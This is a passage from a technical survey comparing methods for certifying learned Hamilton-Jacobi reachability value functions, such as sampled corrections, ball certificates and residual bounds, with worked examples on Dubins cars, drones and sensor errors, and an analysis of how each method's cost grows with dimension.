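On the Dubins car, a faster solver would not be enough. When the car heads straight for the disc from 0.65 m, turning left and turning right are equally good, and V has a sharp valley at that heading, rising by about 0.42 per radian on either side. A sine network is smooth, so if it follows V closely, its slope with respect to the heading must pass through zero near the bottom of the valley. The steering term 1.1 |∂Ṽ/∂θ| vanishes there, while the forward motion still lowers the value at a rate of 0.6 × 0.77 ≈ 0.46.

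The residual is therefore about −0.46 somewhere near the valley, no matter how accurate the network is. A closer fit confines this residual to a narrower strip, which raises L without lowering the residual's maximum magnitude. Over one second, CARe's bound is at least 0.46 m, nearly twice the radius of the disc, even if the actual value error is only a few millimetres.

Jang and Xiao describe a condition that can avoid this problem. The safety half of the proof needs only a lower bound on the residual. If Ṽ never exceeds l, and D_t Ṽ + H ≥ 0 wherever Ṽ ≥ 0, then every state in the learned safe set is safe. If Ṽ stays at or below l but exceeds V by b at some state, the negative residuals along the trajectory from that state must add up to at least b in magnitude.

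Jang and Xiao's network computes several smooth functions and returns the largest. At the valley, one function can represent a left turn and another a right turn, and their maximum has the kink that a single smooth function lacks. The inequality has to hold only for the function that is largest at each point, so taking the maximum preserves it, whereas averaging the functions may not. Jang and Xiao use the inequality as a training target but do not prove that the trained network satisfies it. Instead, they assess the network with Lin and Bansal's sampled correction.

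The same valley limits what a designer can learn from Hofgard's theorem in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. The theorem requires V to be differentiable and the largest residual to go to zero. For the Dubins car, V is not differentiable, and no sequence of sine networks can drive the largest residual to zero near the valley.

Even where V is smooth, the theorem gives no rate of convergence and no constant, so a designer whose network has a largest residual of 0.05 cannot work out how far Ṽ is from V. It also assumes the largest residual is known, although training only samples the residual. CARe provides the missing constant, and the solver proves a bound on the largest residual.

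Hofgard's experiments suggest that training on the largest sampled residual helps. On Air3D, a DeepReach network trained on an average loss for 100,000 epochs (about 16 hours) was least accurate when the two aircraft faced each other. Training it for another 1,000 epochs on the largest residual took about five minutes and noticeably reduced the maximum error.

### Discounted and infinite-horizon values

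CARe's bound grows with the horizon because the residual can shift the value in the same direction at every moment. A discount factor limits this growth. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses one to extend CARe to networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their value function adds up rewards over time instead of recording the smallest margin. With signs reversed to match the convention used here, the system earns a reward only inside the target, so the value is positive where the system can reach the target and zero elsewhere. A reward s seconds from now counts e^(−λs) times as much as one now.

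If the residual is at most e₂ and the error at zero remaining time is at most e₁, the value error is at most the larger of e₂/λ and e₁, where λ is the discount rate. This bound no longer depends on the horizon, but e₂/λ is large when the discount is weak. A second method compares the network's value with the reward over one short time step of length σ plus the discounted value at the next state. Going back one step multiplies an existing error by e^(−λσ) and adds at most m, the largest mismatch. The largest error E therefore satisfies E ≤ m + e^(−λσ)E, so E ≤ m/(1 − e^(−λσ)). With λ = 1 per second and σ = 0.05 seconds, the error can be 20.5 times the largest mismatch.

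Solanki and colleagues applied the residual method to a double integrator, using a network with two hidden layers of 40 sine neurons and no time input. They used dReal to prove that the residual is at most 0.1 for all positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5, which gives an error bound of e = 0.1. The reward is never above 0.5 per second, so the value cannot exceed 0.5, and the bound allows an error of up to a fifth of that maximum. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by about 0.01, and they describe the bound as deliberately conservative.

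The certificate can prove that a state can reach a goal, but not that any state avoids a hazard. A learned value above e proves that the system can reach the target. Proving that it can't would require a learned value below −e, which never occurs because the true value is never negative and the network is within e of it. The "outer" set, which is supposed to contain the whole BRT, is therefore the entire region for any e.

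The residual theorem also lacks a condition at the edge of the region. If a point drifts to the right at speed 1 and never meets the target, its true value is zero, but the function Ce^(λx) also has zero residual for every constant C. The residual alone therefore cannot limit the error. The double integrator has the same problem near the edge. At position 2 and velocity 2, full braking takes another 2 m, and the system leaves the certified box. The proved error bound therefore needs either a region that trajectories cannot leave or a separate check at the region's boundary. The one-step method includes such a condition because it requires every trajectory that starts in the region to be back inside after one step.

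*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) uses the learned function itself to handle the edge of the verified domain. Liu studies a related control problem, in which the value V* is the lowest total cost of steering a system to rest at the origin. The theorem applies to the set of states whose learned cost is below some level, provided that this set does not touch the edge of the domain. The learned cost falls along every trajectory of the learned policy, so a trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it.

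With no time limit and no discount, an absolute limit on the residual may not bound the error at all. Liu gives the example of a state that decays towards zero as xe^(−t). A residual proportional to 1/|log |x|| can stay below any chosen limit, yet it fades so slowly along the trajectory that its total is infinite. Liu therefore requires the residual to be at most a fraction κ of the running cost Q(x), the part of the cost that depends on the state. Adding up along a trajectory then gives

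|Ṽ(x) − V*(x)| ≤ κ V*(x)

and the learned policy costs at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times V* more than the best one.

The residual and Q both approach zero near the origin, so a verifier may report false violations there. Liu therefore bounds the residual's second derivatives within 0.1 of the origin and checks the inequality directly everywhere else. For a pendulum with two state variables and a network with 400 hidden neurons, the certified κ was 0.00022, which means the learned policy's cost is at most 0.044% above the optimal cost. The proof took about two minutes on an Nvidia H100 GPU. With 800 neurons, κ fell to 0.00014 and the time rose to about 11 minutes.

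These networks are far larger than CARe's 16 neurons, partly because Liu used α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for neural networks. The pendulum network has no time input, and its quadratic control cost avoids the abrupt switching between full left and full right steering that creates the valley on the Dubins car. Liu's accuracy therefore does not show that the same tool would give a tight bound for a collision problem. Liu also says verification remains difficult in higher dimensions.

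### Verifying the safe set instead of the value

A safety filter needs a reliable safe set and can do without accurate values. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore leave the value error aside and verify two properties of the learned set for a fixed policy:

- Every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint now.
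- From every state in the set, the policy's next state is also in the set.

By induction, a system that starts in the set stays safe at every later step. Error does not accumulate over time, so the guarantee has no time limit. However, the proof does not show how close the set is to the largest possible safe set.

The value networks have two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. Each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, and for any fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is linear. A mixed-integer linear program uses a binary variable for each neuron to represent whether it is active, and searches for a state that violates one of the two properties. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the set is verified. N neurons allow up to 2^N patterns, and verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours.

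Yang and colleagues reduce the number of activation patterns by adding a penalty when neighbouring states activate different neurons. Because each run of the solver yields only one counterexample, they first use a gradient search along the boundary of the set to find many at once. Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the set, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, they raise the learned value of states outside the set that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step.

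The method produced a verified set for each of the nine systems tested, running on an eight-core desktop processor. The retraining times below include time spent on failed proofs. The last column gives the share of safe states that the verified set contains, with safety judged by 100-step simulations of the same policy.

| System | State variables | Dynamics | Retraining | Final proof | Share kept |
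|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Linear | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Nonlinear | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | Nonlinear | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Linear | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | Nonlinear | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Nonlinear | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | Nonlinear | 322 s | 48.2 s | 59% |
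| Robot dog | 5 | Nonlinear | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | Linear | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The final proof for the six-variable robot arm took less time than the unicycle's because its linear dynamics add no neurons to the program. The arm's retraining was the slowest, with 15 proof attempts, and the verified set contained only 40% of the safe states.

For the robot dog, Yang and colleagues compared their verified network with an earlier, unverified one that had served as a safety filter on a real robot. They found a starting state from which the policy led to a collision with an obstacle. The earlier network marked this state safe, while the verified network marked it unsafe.

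The solver accepts only piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and constraints with neural networks fitted to data. The proof therefore covers the fitted model, and they give no bound on how far that model is from the original equations. Only the double integrator and lane keeping systems have both linear dynamics and linear constraints. For the other seven systems, an engineer would have to bound the model error and verify the set with a matching margin before relying on it for a real machine. CARe and Liu's method work with the nonlinear equations directly, but their published tests use systems with only two state variables.

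*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on the same kind of pipeline, again with neural models of the dynamics and the constraint. It proposes searching for counterexamples systematically across the state space, on the grounds that a local gradient search gives a poorer picture of where the set fails. Better counterexamples may reduce the number of failed proofs, but the final certificate still depends on the fitted models.

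## What each guarantee promises and what it assumes

A designer can call a set of states "safe" on the strength of a ball certificate or of a sampled correction, but the word means something different in each case. For the ball of radius ρ around a state x̄₀, Li and colleagues prove that

there is one control sequence such that, for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x̄₀‖ ≤ ρ and every disturbance with ‖d_t‖ ≤ w, the system reaches the goal without a violation.

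For a set S, Lin and Bansal prove that

P_samples [ P_{x∈S} ( V(x, 0) ≤ 0 ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − β

The inner probability is the chance that a single state, drawn from S the way the program draws its test states, is unsafe. The outer probability is taken over the random draw of the whole batch of test states.

A single failing state would refute the ball certificate but not the sampled guarantee, which allows a small share of such states. In the sampled guarantee, "99.9% safe" describes a random draw from S. It is not the probability that a particular state is safe, because with a fixed policy and no disturbances, a car in a given position either hits the disc or misses it. The operator of a real car is usually interested in the car's current state.

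A proved bound on the value error has the same form as the ball certificate, because |Ṽ − V| ≤ e holds for every state in the region.

### Confidence is not safety

Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶ and ε = 10⁻³. The parameter β bounds the probability of drawing a batch so unrepresentative that a set passes even though more than a thousandth of it is unsafe. Even with a perfectly representative batch, up to a thousandth of the set may be unsafe. Reading 1 − β as the probability of a safe run therefore understates the permitted risk by a factor of 10¹³. For the same batch, requiring more confidence (a smaller β) increases ε.

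ε is a share of starting states, each of which stands for one run of length T, so neither number is a failure rate per hour. If a Dubins car with a one-second horizon drew a fresh random state from S every second, ε = 10⁻³ would allow 3.6 failures an hour on average. But a real car's next state depends on its last one, so the car could drive for a week without reaching a failing state, or reach one on every lap. To get a rate, the designer would have to simulate whole missions from realistic starting conditions, and ε would then limit the share of missions that fail.

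β does not grow with the hours driven if the designer certifies the set once. It does accumulate when the machine certifies new sets as it moves. In their drone-racing simulation, Smith and colleagues ran their local check in 47% of 1,423 control steps, with β = 0.001 each time. At face value, this allows an average of up to 0.67 false certificates over 50 flights. The real figure is far lower, because a bad ball passes a batch of 158 states with probability below 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 in 100 million. Their ε matters more. They set it to 0.1, since a smaller value would have required more simulations than they could run in flight, so up to a tenth of a certified ball may fail.

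### States the sampler rarely draws

Smith and colleagues point out that their ε holds under the sampling distributions, "not the closed-loop runtime distribution", which describes the states the machine meets in use. The gap between the two can be large. Let p(x) be the density of the sampler's states, q(x) the density of the states from which the machine starts its runs, and F the set of failing states in S. If q(x) ≤ 50 p(x) everywhere, then

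∫_F q(x) dx ≤ 50 ∫_F p(x) dx ≤ 50 ε

With ε = 10⁻³, the guarantee allows a failure rate of 5%.

A factor of 50 can arise in an ordinary situation. The undertrained Dubins network failed mostly near a heading of π. Suppose a car drives along a corridor with its heading always within 3.6 degrees of π, a range that covers one fiftieth of the circle. If S is about equally large at every heading and all its failing states lie in this range, the car's failure rate is about 50 times the failing share of S.

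The factor can grow quickly with the number of state variables. A machine that uses only half the range of each of nine variables visits that region 2⁹ = 512 times as often as a uniform sampler. With ε = 10⁻³, the guarantee then allows a failure rate of up to 51%. If the machine uses only a third of each range, the factor is 19,683 and the guarantee no longer limits the failure rate.

Some limit on the difference between the two distributions is necessary. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which applies scenario optimization to parked electric cars that serve as a battery, calls provable guarantees "extremely challenging" without a known connection between the distributions.

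One possible limit is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) adds this distance to the permitted error. A distance of 0.01 would raise ε from 0.1% to 1.1%. For the corridor car the distance is 0.98, so this bound is useless, but the density ratio gives a bound of 5%.

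A designer who knows the ratio q/p can use it to weight the sampled states. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes such a method for cases where some inputs become more or less frequent but each still leads to the same outcomes. A deterministic simulator meets this condition. Weighting adds no new tests, though, and only about 1,514 of 75,683 uniformly drawn states have headings that occur in the corridor. If none of them fails, they support ε ≈ 2.4% at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

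It is better to draw the test states from realistic conditions. Lin and Bansal's binomial theorem holds for any sampling distribution over S, so a designer could use states from recorded flights. But a new controller may take the machine to different states, and the designer would then have to collect new records and test again.

### Starting states chosen by an opponent or a planner

ε does little to limit the failure rate if an opponent can choose the starting state. In the drone race, six of the 12 state variables are the opponent's position and velocity. If the opponent can steer the race into one failing state, it can do so every time, making the failure rate 100% however small ε is. Such a state may not be hard to find. In the corrected set for three Dubins cars, about five states in a million failed. An attacker with the same simulator would need about 200,000 random runs on average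 to find one, fewer than the 303,000 simulations in a four-round correction.

The ball certificate holds for any starting state in the ball, including one that an opponent picks, but it assumes limits on what the opponent does afterwards. Li and colleagues assume that the other drone deviates from its planned acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², although the drones can accelerate at 1 m/s² along each axis. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent that brakes hard to block the way.

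Even without an opponent, a safety filter selects unusual starting states. It hands control to the learned policy only when the learned value has fallen to the threshold, so every handover happens at the surface of S, where a uniform sampler rarely tests. Suppose a Dubins car approaches the disc at 0.6 m/s and the filter checks the value 100 times a second. The handover then happens within 6 mm of the threshold. On an approach path that runs for 1 m inside S, these 6 mm are 0.6% of the path, so handovers fall there about 170 times as often as uniform samples do. With ε = 10⁻³, up to 17% of handovers could fail. The designer can avoid this by sampling handover states directly.

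Re-planning adds a further risk. A Dubins car can finish a successful one-second run 40 cm from the centre of the disc and heading straight for it, so that no steering can prevent a collision in the next second. If a machine re-plans m times, and at most a share ε of the possible states fails each time, the total chance of failure is at most mε. With ten re-plans a second and ε = 10⁻³, this bound reaches 100% after 100 seconds. If the machine also visits some states 50 times as often as the sampler draws them, the bound can reach 100% after two seconds. Letting the policy continue its original run adds no such risk, because the test covered that run to its end.

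Ball certificates are easier to chain. If a new check fails in flight, the machine can keep playing back the last certified sequence until it reaches the goal. The proof does not cover what happens after that and does not require the system to stay at the goal, so Smith and colleagues switch to another controller there.

The selection problem arises in Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's route planner, which keeps a robot inside a certified set so that a recovery policy is available if something goes wrong. They aim for recovery with probability at least 1 − ε from every state along the path, but their theorem applies to a state drawn uniformly from the set. The planner also restricts the robot to positions that are in the set at every heading. If the states at these positions fill only a fraction p of the set, the share of them from which recovery fails can be as large as ε/p.

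The guarantee for the fallback threshold, computed before the mission, averages over random obstacle maps as well as starting states. With ε = 10⁻³, the policy could fail from every state in the set on one map in a thousand. The method therefore tests again on the current map and uses the fallback only if no larger set passes.

### Wind, and opponents that learn

In both papers, Lin and Bansal assume dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x, u), with no disturbance, and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Their proof relies on this assumption because J ≤ V can fail under an adversarial disturbance. For example, a run in calm air can succeed from a state that is unsafe in wind. The restriction is still common. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), a study of spacecraft docking, lists its disturbance-free formulation as the primary limitation.

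A tester can draw a random gust pattern along with each random state. The binomial bound then limits the share of state-and-gust pairs that fail, which is useful if the real wind has the same statistics as the sampled gusts. The bound does not cover every gust the wind could produce.

Another idea is to train an adversary and run the simulations against it. For a policy π and a learned adversary d̂,

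J(x, π, d̂) ≥ min over d of J(x, π, d)

The worst-case margin is the minimum over all allowed disturbances, and the learned adversary is only one of them. A run against it therefore gives an upper bound on that margin, while a safety proof needs a lower bound. If the policy fails, the tester has found a real weakness, but a policy that succeeds might still fail against a stronger adversary. Sampling more starting states does not solve this, because every run uses the same adversary.

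*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends DeepReach to two-player games. During the search for good controls, the adversary follows the slope of the learned value function to push the state towards lower values. The controller uses the same slopes to move towards higher values. Where a slope has the wrong sign, the controller steers towards the hazard and the adversary pushes away from it, so the adversary is weakest where the controller is wrong. Teoh and colleagues also collect data from a sampling search for disturbances that defeat the learned controller. This search doesn't depend on the adversary's slopes, but it tries a finite number of sequences and can miss the worst one. They compare the finished policies in head-to-head matches, which rank the policies but don't certify any of them.

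Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) trains a controller against a disturbance network that sees the control before responding. This makes the adversary stronger, but the paper still describes its response as a local "best-effort worst-case" one. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) notes that a disturbance trained against the learned policy may not be the worst one for the filtered policy that the machine actually uses, so it trains a copy of the adversary against many different control policies. This broadens the test, but the paper's formal guarantees do not automatically carry over to the learned networks.

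A proved limit on drift solves the problem for one fixed control sequence. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray subtract such a limit from the margins of each calm-air run. For their wheeled robot, wind of speed at most a and an unwanted turn rate of at most b can shift the position after t seconds by no more than

a t + ½ v_max b t²

The first term is the direct push. The second arises because the heading error grows to at most bt, which makes the robot drift sideways at a speed of up to v_max b t. In calm air, the Dubins car that starts 0.65 m from the disc's centre, heading straight for it, clears the disc's edge by 5.3 cm after 0.8 seconds. With a = 0.05 m/s and b = 0.1 radians per second, the possible shift is 5.9 cm, so this run counts as a failure. If the sampled states pass this stricter test, then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set can fail under any allowed disturbance. The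 guarantee now covers the worst-case disturbance but is still probabilistic over starting states. Like the ball certificate, it assumes that the robot plays back the recorded controls.

### When the controller misjudges its own state

Simulated policies usually receive the exact state, but a real machine has to estimate it from cameras and other sensors. When a Dubins car is heading straight for the disc, a small estimation error can stop it from turning away. If the estimated heading keeps switching from one side of the centre to the other, the policy alternates between full left and full right lock, and the car continues almost straight ahead.

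Treating this error as just another disturbance does not work in the standard Hamilton-Jacobi formulation, which lets the control respond to the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the difficulty by fixing the controller first. The controller receives x + e in place of the true state x, where e is an estimation error within known limits (not the value error bound of the previous section). The combined system is

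ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d)

The controller is fixed, so the analysis computes the BRT under the most harmful errors and disturbances. Any state outside this BRT is safe with that controller for all errors within the limits.

In their first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues set the error limits wide enough to contain a chosen share of the network's errors on simulated test images. The aircraft's starting state was provably safe for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but controllers with other settings still passed.

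The proof covers every error within the limits, but the limits come from data. If the camera delivered ten images a second, the controller would process 200 in one run. At the rate seen in the test set, an average of 0.64 of these images would have an error beyond the 99.68% limits. One such error may do no harm, but the proof does not apply to a run that contains one. Fog or a different runway could make these errors more common.

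The second test compares worst-case analysis with random sampling. A rover drives among obstacles in the dark, and its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from every grid state with random errors and kept the worst result. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, because random errors largely cancel out instead of pushing the rover in the same direction, as the harmful ones do. The estimates settled after about a tenth of the runs, so a tester who stopped at convergence would have had the wrong answer.

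Lin and colleagues solved both problems on grids, with three state variables each, and they suggest learned solvers for larger systems. Their analysis fills a gap in both methods compared here. Rollouts with exact states do not test how the controller responds to wrong estimates. A ball certificate tolerates an initial error of up to ρ. Later sensor errors cannot affect recorded controls, but a machine that returns to feedback loses this protection.

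### What the worst-case proof takes for granted

The guarantee covers only disturbances within the assumed limit w. In the drone example with ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.1, the drift after ten steps is at most 0.29 m, just inside the gate's 0.3 m margin. If the true limit is 0.2, the drift bound rises to 0.42 m and the proof no longer covers the flight.

Li and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate w from earlier data or a physical model. If w is estimated from data, the guarantee holds only with some probability. Suppose an engineer sets w to the largest of 1,000 independent measurements, and future disturbances follow the same distribution. The disturbance at each new step then has about a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding w, and the chance that this happens at least once in a 15-step run is up to 1.5%. This can easily be larger than the ε of a sampled guarantee, but the certificate does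 not include it.

The proof still holds for an imperfect model if the machine's next state always lies within a known distance m of the model's prediction and the engineer adds m to L_d w at every step. The Lipschitz constants must also be proved upper bounds, since the largest slope found by sampling can be smaller than the true maximum. To account for motion between recorded times, the engineer can reduce the margins. A drone that flies at no more than 0.7 m/s and is recorded every 0.1 seconds is never more than 3.5 cm from a recorded position, so subtracting 3.5 cm from its distance margin to a fixed obstacle is enough.

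Worst-case proofs also differ in which controls they cover. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray object that residual-based proofs certify the set but not the policy. However, in avoidance problems without disturbances, a lower bound on a differentiable network's residual also covers the learned policy, as long as the trajectory stays in the verified region.

### Proofs in real numbers, machines in floating point

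These theorems hold for exact real arithmetic, but computers round almost every result, and this rounding can invalidate a certificate. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where a Lipschitz certificate guarantees that no change to the image smaller than a given radius alters the predicted class.

Rounding errors can make a certifier's results wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that calculated Lipschitz constants of zero for a network with tiny weights. A constant of zero would mean that the output never changes, so the program certified inputs right next to the boundary between two classes. The new certifier avoids this error by computing with exact fractions.

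A checker that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network itself rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes exactly and found false certificates for all three of its image models. For these ordinary networks, the false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

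The result changed when Murray allowed an attacker to set the weights. The attacker can add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancel the addition in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. On a harder set of colour photographs, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

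A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding error, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The rounded network therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error over the whole ball. The method requires activations that computers evaluate exactly, such as ReLU, so it would not cover DeepReach's sine networks.

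For reachability, the effect of rounding depends on what the proof uses the network for. Rounding hardly affects a ball certificate, because the network only supplies a list of controls, and the machine plays back the same numbers however they were rounded. Rounding in the simulated trajectory and the final subtractions still matters, but in double precision it is tiny compared with a margin of a centimetre.

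Residual proofs treat the network as an exact formula, so they ignore rounding error. For a Dubins car, rounding could reverse the steering where ∂Ṽ/∂θ is almost zero. Steering the wrong way lowers Ṽ's rate of change by 2.2 |∂Ṽ/∂θ|, which is tiny there, so a small extra margin should be enough for an ordinary network. The margin would not protect against weights that an attacker had designed to amplify rounding.

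Simulation automatically includes rounding effects, as long as the test computer and the deployed machine do arithmetic the same way. A drone that runs a lower-precision copy of the network flies with a slightly different policy from the one simulated. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that change their behaviour depending on the precision or order of operations they detect. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks. Such a network could also behave well in every simulation and fail on the drone.

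### Assumptions common to both methods

Both methods assume that the model of the machine is accurate. Suppose worn tyres reduce the Dubins car's maximum turn rate from 1.1 to 0.9 radians per second. A car heading straight for the disc then needs to start at least 0.63 m from the disc's centre to avoid it, instead of 0.58 m. Starts between these distances on that heading are unsafe, but both methods could accept them. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because they would all use the wrong turn rate, and β accounts only for unlucky sampling.

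Both guarantees also assume that the margin function describes the real hazard, and both cover only a limited time horizon. If the obstacle is 10 cm wider than the designer believes, both methods certify safety for an obstacle of the wrong size. Simulators that record the margin only at discrete times can miss a brief collision, just as a discrete-time certificate can.

The table compares the sampled guarantee with the two kinds of worst-case proof.

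| | Sampled correction | Ball certificate | Value error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe | Every state in the ball can reach the goal safely | The learned value is within e of the true value at every state in the region |
| Model knowledge | A simulator | A simulator and proved Lipschitz constants | The equations of motion and the network's formula |
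| Disturbances | None in the original theorems; all within a limit if a proved drift bound is added | All within the limit w | Only those included in the verified equation |
| Role of the policy | The test covers the learned policy as simulated | The policy supplies controls, which the machine must play back | The policy needs a separate argument |
| Meaning of a failed check | The policy fails from that state, but another policy might succeed | Inconclusive: the ball may still be safe | The proposed bound is too small, or the solver raised a false alarm |
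| Main way to be misled | The machine often visits states that the sampler rarely drew | The model or the disturbance limit is wrong | The model is wrong, or trajectories leave the verified region |

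## How the cost of each method grows with dimension

Grid solvers stop being practical at about five or six state variables, so a method for checking learned value functions is most useful above that size. Whether it still works there depends on the time for one check, the number of checks a whole region requires, and the volume of safe states the method excludes. These quantities grow with dimension at very different rates.

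### One check

A rollout takes only slightly more computation as the number of state variables rises. Lin and Bansal used a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons for the Dubins car, and Feng and colleagues used the same size for a system with 40 state variables. The 37 extra inputs add about 19,000 weights to the original 527,000, or less than 4%. The equations of motion also take longer to evaluate, but for most machines this time grows no faster than the number of pairs of interacting parts.

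A sampled correction also draws its test states at random and discards those below the current level. If a share p of the space lies above the level, collecting N test states takes N/p draws on average. For the three Dubins cars, p is 0.56, so a batch of 75,683 states takes about 135,000 draws. If the set instead spans half the range of every variable, p falls to 1/4,096 in 12 dimensions, and the same batch takes 310 million draws. In 40 dimensions it takes 8 × 10¹⁶, which is infeasible even though each draw requires only one network evaluation. The designer would have to restrict the sampling to a smaller region that still contains the set.

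For the ball certificates of Li and colleagues, the computation needed for one check grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, n. Other tools that follow a set of states along a single trajectory can also keep the computation polynomial. Shen and Chou describe each reachable set mainly by a matrix with n rows and n + 1 columns, which has 5,256 entries for n = 72. They keep only some of the terms that describe curvature, because the total number of these terms grows with n³.

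### Covering a region with balls

Dimension becomes a problem when a designer wants to certify a whole region in advance. For example, a designer might cover a cube with sides of length 1 using balls of radius 0.1, the radius in Li and colleagues' timing tests. In three dimensions, each ball has a volume of 0.0042, so at least 239 balls are needed to cover the cube. In 12 dimensions, each ball has a volume of (π⁶/720) × 10⁻¹², so at least about 750 billion are needed.

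These are lower limits, because balls cannot fill a cube without overlapping or sticking out. Dividing the cube into small cubes that each fit inside a ball guarantees a cover. The small cubes' sides can be at most 0.2/√n long, so each axis needs 5√n of them, rounded up. The last column of the table assumes ten checks a second, the rate that Li and colleagues report for their certificates.

| State variables | Balls needed, lower limit | Balls on a simple grid | Time for the lower limit |
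|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 239 | 729 | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 190,000 | 4.8 million | 5.4 hours |
| 9 | 300 million | 38 billion | 350 days |
| 12 | 750 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2,400 years |

The sampled correction uses 75,683 rollouts per batch in every row. By this count, covering the cube with balls takes less computation only up to four or five state variables, where a grid solver could compute the true value function anyway. With a thousand processors, the 12-dimensional job would still take at least 2.4 years, and doubling the cube's side length would multiply the number of balls by 4,096.

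Part of the problem is that a ball fills less of the smallest cube around it as the dimension grows, from 52% in three dimensions to only 0.03% in 12. Covering the 12-dimensional unit cube with boxes that reach 0.1 in both directions along each axis would take 5¹², or 244 million, of them. However, the corners of such a box are 0.35 from its centre, so the simple Lipschitz test would have to pass with ρ = 0.35. In the drone race, this is already more than the 0.3 m margin at the gate, before the drones have moved.

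### How the drone certificate avoids the count

Li and colleagues certified states of a 12-dimensional system without covering its state space. In flight, the program checks one ball around the current state, so the size of the surrounding region does not matter. For offline use, they propose a list of states whose balls together cover the part of the space the designer cares about, such as the area near the gate.

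The size of that part matters less than the number of variables that change within it. Li and colleagues plot their results over the horizontal position of the controlled vehicle, and the two hardware starts they describe in full differ only in the controlled drone's position. If the other ten variables are fixed, 64 balls on a square grid cover a slice with sides of length 1. These balls fill less than one ten-billionth of the 12-dimensional cube, so they provide almost no information about a start at a different speed or with the opponent elsewhere.

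A designer can also define the certified set as all states whose ball would pass the test, without listing them. Running the test at a given state then shows whether that state belongs to the set. Li and colleagues estimate the volumes of their certified sets from 10,000 random states. Such an estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point in any dimension, but it only measures statistically how often the test passes. The deterministic guarantee covers only the balls that the program has checked.

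### What a fixed sample size gives up

Lin and Bansal's formula for the sample size N does not contain n, the number of state variables. The proof uses only whether each rollout fails, and the distribution of the number of failures in N independent trials does not depend on n. The scenario theorem depends on the number of decision variables, but the correction has only one, the level δ.

The sample size stays the same as the dimension n grows, but the guarantee becomes weaker because unsafe states can span more of each axis. Suppose the corrected safe set is a cube and all its unsafe states lie in a smaller cube. With ε = 10⁻³, the smaller cube may fill a thousandth of the volume, so its sides may be as long as (10⁻³)^(1/n) times the side of the larger cube. This is 10% in three dimensions, 46% in nine, 56% in 12 and 84% in 40.

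For three Dubins cars, an unsafe region of this size could contain every state in which each car is inside a given rectangle, 46% as wide and 46% as long as the map, and its heading is within a given 167-degree range. An engineer would call this a common traffic situation. A trained network's failures are more likely to lie along the boundary of the safe set than to fill such a cube, but the guarantee alone does not rule this out.

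To make the two methods more comparable, a designer could choose a sample large enough to rule out any completely unsafe ball of radius 0.1 inside the unit cube. The permitted share ε must then be smaller than the ball's volume. The last column below gives the number of rollouts this requires at β = 10⁻¹⁶, for one fixed set and a batch without failures.

| State variables | Rollouts for ε = 10⁻³ | Side of the unsafe cube that may remain | Rollouts to exclude an unsafe ball |
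|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75,683 | 10% | 8,800 |
| 6 | 75,683 | 32% | 7.1 million |
| 9 | 75,683 | 46% | 11 billion |
| 12 | 75,683 | 56% | 28 trillion |

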